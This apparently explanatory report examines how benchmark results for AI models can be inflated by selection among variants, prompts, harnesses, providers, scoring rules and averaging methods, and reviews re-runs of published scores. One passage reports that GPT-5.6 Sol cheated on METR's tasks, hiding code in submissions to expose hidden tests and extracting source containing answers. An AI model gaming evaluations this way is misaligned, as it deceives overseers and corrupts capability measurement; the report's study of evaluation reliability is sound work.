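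The claim to be tested is that at least one of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival. Yang and Chen assume that all the variants are exactly as good as the rival, because among the cases where the claim is false, this one allows the largest leads by luck. They divide the luck in each score into a part that every model shares, a part that only the developer's variants share, and a part that belongs to one variant. The first part cancels when they subtract the rival's score. Choosing the best variant inflates the lead only through the last part, as in the formula above. They use this model to compute how large *z*, now the lead divided by its standard error, must be to limit false claims to 5%.

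With one variant, the threshold is 1.645. For more, Yang and Chen use 27 as an example because Meta reportedly tested that many variants privately on Chatbot Arena before one release. Twenty-seven independent tries would raise the threshold to about 2.90. If the variants' scores are correlated, it is lower:

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed (*z*) | Independent tries with the same threshold |
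|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

These values assume a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival. Twenty-seven variants are equivalent to only 5 to 19 independent tries because each new variant shares most of its luck with the others. All the variants are also compared with the same rival, so bad luck for the rival increases every variant's lead at once, and trying more variants doesn't add to that increase.

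How many hidden variants a lead can withstand depends on a correlation that outsiders cannot observe, so Yang and Chen report a sensitivity curve, which gives the largest tolerable number for each assumed correlation. Their main example is the first-placed model on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Its lead was about 1 point (*z* = 2.61). The lead withstands 13 hidden variants if the correlation is at least 0.42, 17 if it is at least 0.56, 30 at 0.71 and 165 at 0.86. Allowing for uncertainty in the curve's other inputs, which are also estimates, reduces these numbers to 7, 8, 11 and 30.

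The assumed correlation has to hold for every pair of variants, not just on average. If a developer has many near-copies of one model and a single variant that differs from them, the average correlation will be high, but the different variant will still give the developer another real chance at a lucky score.

### Which correlation?

Researchers can estimate a plausible correlation by training families of variants, as Yang and Chen did, but the answer depends heavily on how they calculate it. One of Yang and Chen's families had five variants of a small Qwen model, which they tested on MMLU (14,042 questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (1,319 mathematics problems). The correlation between two variants was typically 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they used the score that would determine the ranking, the plain average of the two benchmark accuracies.

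The gap arises because accuracy is noisier on a smaller benchmark. GSM8K had 9% of the questions but contributed about 91% of the variance of the average score, and the variants' results on it correlated at only 0.40. MMLU, where they correlated at 0.94, largely determined the pooled correlation but hardly affected the ranking. An auditor who put the pooled value of 0.90 into the winner's curse formula would multiply *s* by 0.32 instead of the correct 0.73, and so would underestimate the inflation by more than half.

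The right correlation also depends on how a new test would differ from the original. The figure of 0.46 assumes new questions on the same subjects. Yang and Chen also resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, to represent a test with a different mix of subjects. The correlation for the same five variants then rose to 0.92, because the same subjects were easy or hard for all of them. The lower value is appropriate for judging whether a lead would hold on new questions, and the higher value for judging whether it would hold on a new choice of subjects.

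The correlation between variants also depends on how they were trained. Variants fine-tuned on example answers had typical correlations of 0.42 to 0.58 on the ranked score, while variants trained on preferences between answers reached 0.81. All of these are modified public models, and nobody outside the large companies knows how closely their unreleased variants resemble each other.

### An audit of 394 leads

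Yang and Chen applied their method to the original Open LLM Leaderboard, using data on 395 models and 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than the next model below it from another provider. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to pass even the ordinary test for a single variant. The median *z* was 0.17, about a tenth of what the test requires.

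Noise in a single honest run is enough to produce leads of this size, so the leaderboard is a poor place to look for evidence that developers report only their best results. Doing so would still help them, because a developer with a few extra tries could easily climb several ranks among models this close together. The 394 claims are not separate findings, since most models appear in two of them. They also don't show that the whole ranking is noise, because models far apart on the list can differ clearly even if neighbours do not.

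Only the top three places had leads that passed the ordinary test. The third-placed model's lead (*z* = 1.81) is no longer supported if the developer tried three or more variants. With 27 hidden variants, the first-placed model's lead is supported only if the correlation between variants is at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for estimated inputs. Yang and Chen measured these correlations in public families on the leaderboard's own score, and the highest minimum for any family was 0.79. For second place (*z* = 3.26), the method gives no result at a correlation of 0.56. This is because the model's score and its rival's have a correlation of 0.87, which limits the calculation to correlations between variants of about 0.75 or more. A cruder correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tries and is valid for any correlation, still supports that lead with 27 variants.

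On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model led its rival with a *z* of 3.01, and that lead remained supported under every adjustment in the main audit. Hidden selection therefore changes the verdict for a narrow band of leads that pass an ordinary significance test but fail once the test accounts for a few dozen tries.

### What the method assumes

The calculation treats scores as normally distributed, which fits well on benchmarks with thousands of questions. It takes each pair of models as given and ignores contamination. Its most demanding assumption is that the developer fixed the set of candidate variants before seeing any benchmark results, though the developer may choose among them in any way. Many developers instead test a variant, study its errors and build the next one in response, and Yang and Chen state that their guarantee does not cover this. They had no private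 development records, so they could not confirm the assumption for any of the leads they audited.

Feedback from earlier results can make selection worse, because it helps developers steer towards the quirks of the test instead of finding them by chance. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines developers who adapt each submission to the results of the last. In its experiments, when developers got feedback on several criteria at once, the gap between leaderboard scores and scores on held-out data widened, and the wrong entry came first more often. The paper also finds limits to the protection from having a leaderboard respond only to clear improvements on the previous best, as a safeguard called the Ladder does.

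A model whose lead fails the test may well still be better than its rival. Failure means that luck and selection could have produced a lead of that size under the assumed number of variants and correlation. It is not evidence that the developer privately tested any variants. A lead that passes shows that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the rival, but not necessarily the submitted one. The same threshold still keeps the overall risk of endorsing a submitted model that is no better than its rival at or below 5%, if the assumptions hold and the standard error is accurate.

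## Controlled experiments: how much one model's score moves

The formula for the winner's curse accounts for chance variation in scores, but configurations also have real effects, which researchers can measure by changing one choice at a time. The difference between the resulting scores shows how much an evaluator could raise the reported score by selecting a configuration. It doesn't show whether a developer did this, because a 10-point gap between two harnesses is the same size whether the developer tried both or only one.

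Such gaps are also easy to overrate. Researchers usually report the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and noise alone will produce some difference. If identical runs of a test vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of four runs will differ by about 4 points on average. The "up to" figures in abstracts tend to be inflated further because they are the largest of many gaps, which is a form of the winner's curse.

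### Prompts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) changed the formatting of prompts without altering their meaning and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points in LLaMA-2-13B, a now-obsolete open-weight model from Meta. The sensitivity remained in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included more worked examples. A format's performance with one model only weakly predicted its performance with another. Giving every model the same prompt therefore doesn't make a comparison neutral, since the prompt may suit one model better than the others.

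Current reasoning models seem much steadier on multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 questions out of 198. Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant and that repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much, so the experiment is poor evidence that the settings mattered. A news report, The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, nevertheless gives the range as an example of how settings change results. A developer could still publish only the 80% score, but it could have done the same by rerunning a single configuration and choosing the best result.

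Wording may matter more when the task is open-ended. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature from another planet and scores how novel its structure is. Across six wordings of the request, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 3.20 to 5.40. Both models did best when asked to "picture" an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth". Claude led by more than a point with that wording and with the original, Gemini led with three others, and the two tied with the sixth, so either company could have found a prompt that put its model ahead.

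That experiment used only ten responses per wording, and two of Gemini's three leads were 0.2 points or less, which could easily be noise. One of the rewordings also specified that the creature had "evolved", so the task was arguably slightly different. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter design for multiple-choice tests, in which researchers paraphrase each question five times, check that the meaning has not changed, and keep the answer options in their original order.

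### Harnesses

Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. It also cites a leaderboard for a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, on which one model's score moved by nearly 48 points between harnesses.

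Some of the largest gaps come from models that cannot use the harness reliably. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different harness. In their runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and each such failure meant failing the task. They note that developers tune their models to some harnesses more than others. Some harnesses also write several solutions and choose among them before submitting, which raises the score but uses more computation.

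A harness can also score poorly because evaluators connected it badly to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Publishing the lower score as a fair test of that harness would be misleading, because it mostly reflects the evaluators' adapter.

When the harnesses work properly, the differences tend to be smaller. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared harnesses using the same models and tasks and found gaps in pass rate of 0 to 8 points. Only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. The harnesses differed much more, by up to 40 times, in how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) they used per solved task. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, ran Claude Opus 4.6 and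 GPT-5.2 in three harnesses and likewise found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. The harness can still matter with so small a share, because single pass-or-fail outcomes vary greatly for other reasons. If about half the runs succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.7 points between harnesses, compared with about 8 points between models. An effect of that size is too small to make a weak model look strong, but large enough to change the order of two models with close scores.

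Averages over models also understate how much the choice of harness can change one model's score, because the best harness for one model may be a poor choice for another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how reliably four models followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. Averaged over the models, the harnesses scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. The model qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four in a harness with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant in one where it had to search for the policy (82.1%). For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranks are unreliable, and the difference in harness effects between models narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports the same pattern on programming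 tasks, where no harness led consistently and which one scored higher depended on the model.

A developer can try several harnesses and needs only one that is better for its own model, even if that harness is no better on average. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison by Starace that supports this concern. The study tested five models in three harnesses, and one model's score moved by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. This figure is second-hand. Preregistration makes it less likely that the researcher chose the comparison for its result, but 28 points is still the largest of several gaps.

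In one agent benchmark that *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified in one simple harness rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Few working harnesses move a score by 24 points, so harness choice can't account for most of the progress between those two models.

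Most of these studies ran each combination once, but a harness effect means little unless it is larger than the difference between two identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* notes that earlier studies had not measured that difference. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the combination of the two, and repetition. It fixes the model version, servers, time limit and random seeds, but lets each harness keep its own prompts and stopping rules because these are part of the harness.

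### Model providers

Epoch AI tested the same open-weight model, GLM-4.6, on the same GPQA-Diamond questions through many of the companies that offer it online. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the model scored about 80% with the best of 15 providers and below 40% with the worst.

The low scores came largely from technical faults. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and the rejections counted as wrong answers. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised maximum length. When Epoch AI reached gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning-effort setting did not reach the model, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. The choice of interface can affect scores even without a third party. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between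 its own interface and the standard one that most evaluators use.

Nobody would defend a 40% score that results largely from failed requests, so most of this range falls outside the usual definition of researcher degrees of freedom. But the evaluator still chooses whether to investigate. A company might test its own model on its own servers and a rival's open-weight model through a faulty provider. If it accepts the rival's low score without checking, the comparison will favor its own model, and it may not notice that anything is wrong.

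### Scoring rules and statistical models

A scoring rule can change a result more than any of these choices. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

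| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure keeps a model from raising its score by cheating, but it assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Discarding the run avoids that assumption, but here it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the run as a success is perhaps the hardest rule to defend, because it credits the model with work that it may not be able to do.

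METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The choice among them also affects where the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would have been far ahead of both. METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

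This is close to the opposite of selective reporting. METR could have followed its standard rule and published only the 11.3-hour estimate without breaking any norm, but readers would not have known how much the estimate depended on that rule. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication and could have blocked conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

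The statistics behind the time horizon leave room for choice too. In a note from March 2026, METR described its model, in which the probability that an AI system completes a task is

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half.

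The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems sometimes fail them. A few such failures make the whole fitted curve flatter. For the strongest systems, there are too few very long tasks to constrain the other end, so a flatter curve gives a longer horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to a pass on every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better.

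METR then tried other reasonable analyses of the same runs:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 h 59 min |
| One value of β for all AI systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Using one value of β for all systems predicted performance on held-out tasks better than any other method METR tried, including its usual one. The correction for task lengths is more speculative, because it extrapolates from the effect of adding extra errors to the data. But it addresses a real weakness. In an earlier update, METR disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

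Each change in the table shortens the horizon, and two together cut it by more than half. An analyst who wanted a less alarming number could have reached 5 hours by defensible steps. Many of the alternatives have the opposite effect on the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes four times out of five, and lengthen it. Still, METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside its published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The choice of method can therefore mislead mainly those who read only the headline number. In a January 2026 METR post, one of the time-horizon research's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

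### Leaving out data

The effect of excluding items depends on how much they contribute to the result. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems. If the benchmark's own leaderboard had left out the same tasks, GPT-5 Mini would have scored 59.8% instead of 59.9%. Dropping 16 tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if a model solved every other task and none of these.

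METR's private-tasks analysis left out 34 public tasks from a set of 228, and for most models the 50% time horizon changed by only 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because the analysis excluded a handful of long machine-learning tasks on which it had done unusually well. The drop could be a sign that the model had been trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how few long tasks there are.

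Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* to σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ is the logistic function. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking to confirm that the order changed. In a public set of 57,477 votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

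Both votes were upsets in which one of the leaders lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets carry extra weight in this kind of statistical model because a loss pulls down a model's estimated strength in proportion to how likely it was to win, which is 0.5 against an equal and, say, 0.9 against a much weaker opponent. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, suggested to The Decoder that such voters may have misclicked, though "we can never know what was in the user's mind at that time."

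The result is a worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the order, and no operator could justify deleting two hand-picked votes. The experiment shows that the top two models were practically tied, and Huang and colleagues also attribute the fragility of some rankings to such near-ties. Using the same method, they changed the top team in a historical ranking of basketball teams by removing 17 of 109,892 games. On MT-bench, a smaller comparison of AI models, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this greater stability to MT-bench's expert judges and carefully written questions, but it also has only six models, which may be further apart.

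When the top models are this close, ordinary rules for processing votes could decide their order. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and its developers have also suggested dropping ties. Both rules are easy to defend, and each affects far more than two votes.

### Choosing how to average

Suppose two models, A and B, have taken three tests, and two weaker models, C and D, are available for comparison.

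| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 35 | 35 | 75 |

Model A has a higher average score than model B, 63.3 against 56.7. But many leaderboards rank by mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the tests. If only A and B are compared, B wins two of the three tests and ranks first. If C and D are added, A wins seven of its nine comparisons and B wins six, so A ranks first even though neither model's scores have changed. An evaluator can therefore change which model ranks first by choosing the averaging rule or which other models to include.

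Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, used social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to study averaging rules. They treated each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, and asked how many tests a developer would have to train on to put its model in first place. For the 57 subjects of MMLU, the median across 22 models was 16 subjects if the leaderboard used the ordinary average, 23 if it used the median score, and 44.5 if it used the mean win rate. On 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the figures were 13, 12 and 22.

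These results concern contamination, in which a developer trains on test data, rather than selective reporting, which would mean choosing the averaging rule after seeing the scores. They are indirectly relevant to selective reporting because a developer that tunes its prompts to a few tests can gain a lot on those tests, and an ordinary average rewards such gains more than mean win rate does. The calculation also assumes, in the developer's favor, that training on a test raises the score there to 100% and harms nothing else.

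Mean win rate is harder to rig by training, but only the ordinary average is unaffected by the trick with C and D. HELM, a long-running evaluation project at Stanford, began with mean win rate because its tests used metrics on different scales. In 2025 it adopted the average score for a new leaderboard, partly because mean win rate depends on which models are compared. Both choices had sound reasons, and an evaluator with a favourite model could cite either reason to justify the method that ranks that model higher.

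### When the best configuration is the right one

Evaluators should sometimes test many configurations and report the best score. If the question is what a model can do at most, a score from an unsuitable harness is an underestimate. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

The best configuration matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker needs only one that works. The attacker may have months to find it, while an evaluator often has weeks. An evaluator who had seen only the 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 would have badly underestimated a model that could reach 57.6%. METR judged in 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research or of replicating itself out of control, and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper limit of 5 hours 50 minutes. The reasoning behind that judgment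 would be much weaker if a better harness could raise the time horizon far beyond the upper limit. A developer that prefers a low score on a dangerous-capability test can get one by trying too few configurations.

Eliciting a model's best performance justifies searching for the best configuration, but evaluators still need to score that configuration again on separate tasks. Skipping this step is somewhat excusable in a safety test, where overestimating the model's capabilities errs on the side of caution, but not when a company is advertising its product.

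The best configuration is suitable for estimating typical performance only if customers will use it. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 55.4% in Claude Code is a fair guide for someone who buys Claude Code, but a poor one for a programmer who runs the model in their own harness.

A fair comparison between models requires equal effort in configuring each one. If a company compared that 55.4% with a rival's score from the standardised harness, it would credit its model with 9.5 points that came from the harness. It could avoid this by running both models in the standardised harness, or by giving every model the same budget for finding its best configuration.

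Companies tend to publish higher scores than others obtain. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that companies' scores on SWE-bench Verified are consistently higher than the best open-source results, by 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models and by about 7 for GPT-5 variants (80.0% against 72.8%). It attributes the smaller gaps to better prompts, extra computation and choosing among candidate solutions, and warns that differences in model version complicate the larger one. Reporting the best of several evaluation runs would produce the same pattern, and readers cannot tell from the published totals whether a gap comes from that or from honest efforts to get the model's best performance.

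## Re-runs of published scores: prompts, seeds and fresh test data

Re-runs by other people should score above the published result about as often as below it if developers published a typical run, but mostly below it if they published their best one.

### Reported scores among forty prompts

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, made this comparison for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it by meaning. Many of these models read a short instruction along with the text. MTEB, a widely used embedding benchmark and leaderboard, tests each model with one instruction per task, and developers may supply their own.

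Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six open-weight models on 11 English tasks, such as searching Wikipedia and classifying the sentiment of tweets. Three language models each wrote 15 prompts per task, of which 38 to 45 per task remained after near-duplicates were removed. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran every model with every prompt, then checked where the score reported on MTEB fell in the distribution of scores.

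Some reported scores were unusually high and others unusually low. Qwen3's score on the Wikipedia task was in a cluster near the top of its distribution. The three BGE models had reported scores near the bottom on several tasks, and a few scores were far below the typical range. Overall, most models had reported scores above the median.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call this pattern "prompt hacking", a term they take from Qiu and colleagues. It means reporting a single favourable prompt without changing the model or breaking the leaderboard's rules. They compare it to p-hacking and stress that it need not be deliberate.

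A score above the median is weak evidence of selection. A developer who tried ten prompts and kept the best would land at about the 91st percentile on average. But a developer who picked prompts at random would still beat the median on at least eight of 11 tasks about 11% of the time. Among six developers who picked at random, there is about an even chance that at least one would do this.

The reported prompts also look better because some of the comparison prompts are vague. One task is to spot counterfactual statements in Amazon reviews, such as a customer's wish that a product had some feature. The model KaLM scored 0.81 with its worst prompt, "Assign a category to this text:", and 0.96 with its best, which named the task. MTEB's prompt for KaLM also names the task. A prompt that explains the task should beat vague ones even if nobody selected it for its score.

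Developers may instead report the prompt they trained the model with, in which case the model would do well on familiar wording even if nobody had compared alternatives. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen did not test this, but their list of default prompts allows a partial check. Qwen3, KaLM and multilingual-e5-large come from different developers, yet their prompts are nearly identical. Developers who had each searched for the best prompt for their own model would be unlikely to arrive at such similar wording, so the prompts more likely come from a shared source, either the benchmark's defaults or a common training recipe. The BGE models use "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" for every task, including classifying the sentiment of tweets, where anyone tuning prompts for a higher score would have replaced it.

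The prompts for these six models suggest that developers did not select them task by task. Proving the training explanation would still require knowing the training prompts and testing paraphrases of them. The distinction matters to users because, if a model does best with the wording it was trained on, its score is accurate for people who copy the documented prompt but too high for those who write their own.

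Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also simulated how prompt selection could change the ranking. They gave one model its best prompt on every task and left its rivals with the defaults. In the paper's main text, bge-large rises from fifth place to third. In the appendix, which averages ranks across 1,000 resampled versions of the leaderboard, its mean rank improves only from 4.05 to 3.90, and it stays behind the model it overtakes in the main text. There, bge-small improves most, from 5.58 to 4.24, and none of the top three models gains a place. Every model can reach first place, or come close, if all its rivals get their worst prompts. A developer could arrange this in its own paper if it runs all the models itself, but not on a public leaderboard.

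All six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more or less sensitive to prompts.

### Random seeds and claimed gains in mathematics

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-ran published models reputed to be better at mathematical reasoning. Researchers had built most of these by further training an existing open-weight model. Some were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Others were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates solutions written by a stronger model.

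AIME 2024, a popular test for such models, has 30 competition problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices of words. Scores on AIME 2024 moved by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature also moved average scores by up to 15 points, and using a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8. The original evaluations had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and averaged scores over 1 to 64 runs.

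The winner's curse is severe on a test this noisy. R1-Distill-1.5B, a small DeepSeek model and the starting point for many of the others, averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The best of ten runs would average about 36%. The strongest of the models meant to improve on it averaged 37.0%, so a laboratory could have reported nearly the same gain by running the original model ten times and publishing the best score.

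Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested all the models in one setup, with the same hardware and software, ten seeds for the small tests, and the best settings they could find for each model. For some of these models, the table gives the change in average score from the starting model on AIME 2024 and the newer AIME 2025.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 (1.5B) | Reinforcement | +2.6 | +0.4 |
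| STILL-3 (1.5B) | Reinforcement | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL (1.5B) | Reinforcement | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | Reinforcement | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR (7B) | Reinforcement | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| s1.1 (7B) | Supervised | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| OpenThinker (7B) | Supervised | +18.2 | +18.7 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME and two other tests, but the re-run showed no statistically significant improvement. Lucky seeds are unlikely to explain the difference, because according to Hochlehnert and colleagues the original scores were averages of 32 runs, which would shrink the seed noise to about a point. The reported gain could have come from a difference in settings or hardware, from a baseline tested under worse conditions, or from choosing the version of the model that did best on the test, but the re-run does not show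 which.

Among the models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR's improvement as robust. The distinction is slight, since FastCuRL scores within about 3 points of DeepScaleR on all six tests they used. They also note that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the range of scores that R1-Distill-1.5B produces on its own. That is a good reason to distrust a single run, but an average of ten runs is much more precise, and an 8-point difference between two such averages is unlikely to be seed noise.

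Many gains survived re-testing. The supervised models consistently beat the models they were trained from, on both old and new tests. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had not yet learned to reason at length. Oat-Zero, for instance, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a test of 500 problems. That improvement was real, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model already scored 82.9%.

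AIME 2025 is the closest thing here to fresh test data. Several reinforcement-trained models lost most or all of their lead on it, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The developers may have tuned their methods to AIME 2024, or its problems may have been in the training data. AIME 2025 may also be harder, which would shrink every difference between weak models.

### A tie that depended on one setting

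*Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, September 2026) examined three projects that had built language models for Hungarian. In one of them, Csibi and colleagues made Racka-4B by training Qwen3-4B further on Hungarian text. Their paper reported practically the same average for the two models on a group of translated benchmarks, 45.4 for Racka and 45.3 for Qwen. In the *Made in Hungary* re-run, Racka averaged 55.3 and Qwen 71.0.

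Most of those benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and Csibi and colleagues had scored them by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Racka and Qwen are both reasoning models, but this method didn't let them reason before answering. Osváth and colleagues let them reason, used the recommended sampling settings and averaged five runs. In another of their tests, on the Hungarian MMLU questions in a benchmark called HuGME, turning reasoning on reversed the ranking. Racka led 42.0 to 37.1 with reasoning off, and Qwen led 70.7 to 34.1 with it on.

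Csibi and colleagues had treated the two models equally and had reasons for their choices. On another benchmark, OpenHuEval, they turned reasoning off because the benchmark's code could not handle it and because small reasoning models tend to get stuck in loops. Osváth and colleagues answer that an evaluator can strip out the reasoning before scoring, and that the loops come from settings Qwen's developers warn against. Nothing indicates that Csibi and colleagues tried both settings and kept the one that suited Racka. But a team whose new model has just matched its predecessor has less reason to question the setup than a team whose model has just lost by 16 points, so forking paths can bias results even when no runs are hidden.

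Csibi and colleagues' scores on a third benchmark, HuLU, cannot be compared with anyone else's. They used its public validation questions, whereas the official leaderboard uses a hidden test set, and they mentioned this only in a table caption. They also altered the scoring scripts without describing the changes. Osváth and colleagues did not re-run HuLU, so nobody knows whether the scores are too high.

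Osváth and colleagues work at the research centre that released the PULI models, which compete with Racka. They criticise those models too, reporting that ChatPULI's developers included 7,344 HuLU prompts in its training data and that it scored below its starting model on four of the five translated benchmarks.

### Rebuilt test sets and Kaggle contests

Older evidence from outside language modelling is much more reassuring. By 2019, researchers had spent about a decade comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and had often tuned their models on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They repeated the original procedure, drawing pictures from the same sources and giving labellers the same instructions.

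Every model did worse on them, by the margins given earlier, and the drop on ImageNet was large enough to cancel about five years of progress. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let *A* be a model's accuracy on the old test set *S*, on the new test set *S*′, or on an unlimited supply of images like those in the old set (*D*) or the new one (*D*′). Then

*A*(*S*) − *A*(*S*′) = [*A*(*S*) − *A*(*D*)] + [*A*(*D*) − *A*(*D*′)] + [*A*(*D*′) − *A*(*S*′)]

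The first bracket is the inflation from tuning models to the old test set, the second is the effect of harder images, and the third is chance in the choice of new images, which is rarely more than a point at these test-set sizes. Comparing many models can help separate the first two brackets, which is impossible with one model's scores. Later models followed more years of tuning on the same images, so their scores should have dropped the most if tuning were the problem.

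They lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Straight lines fit the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

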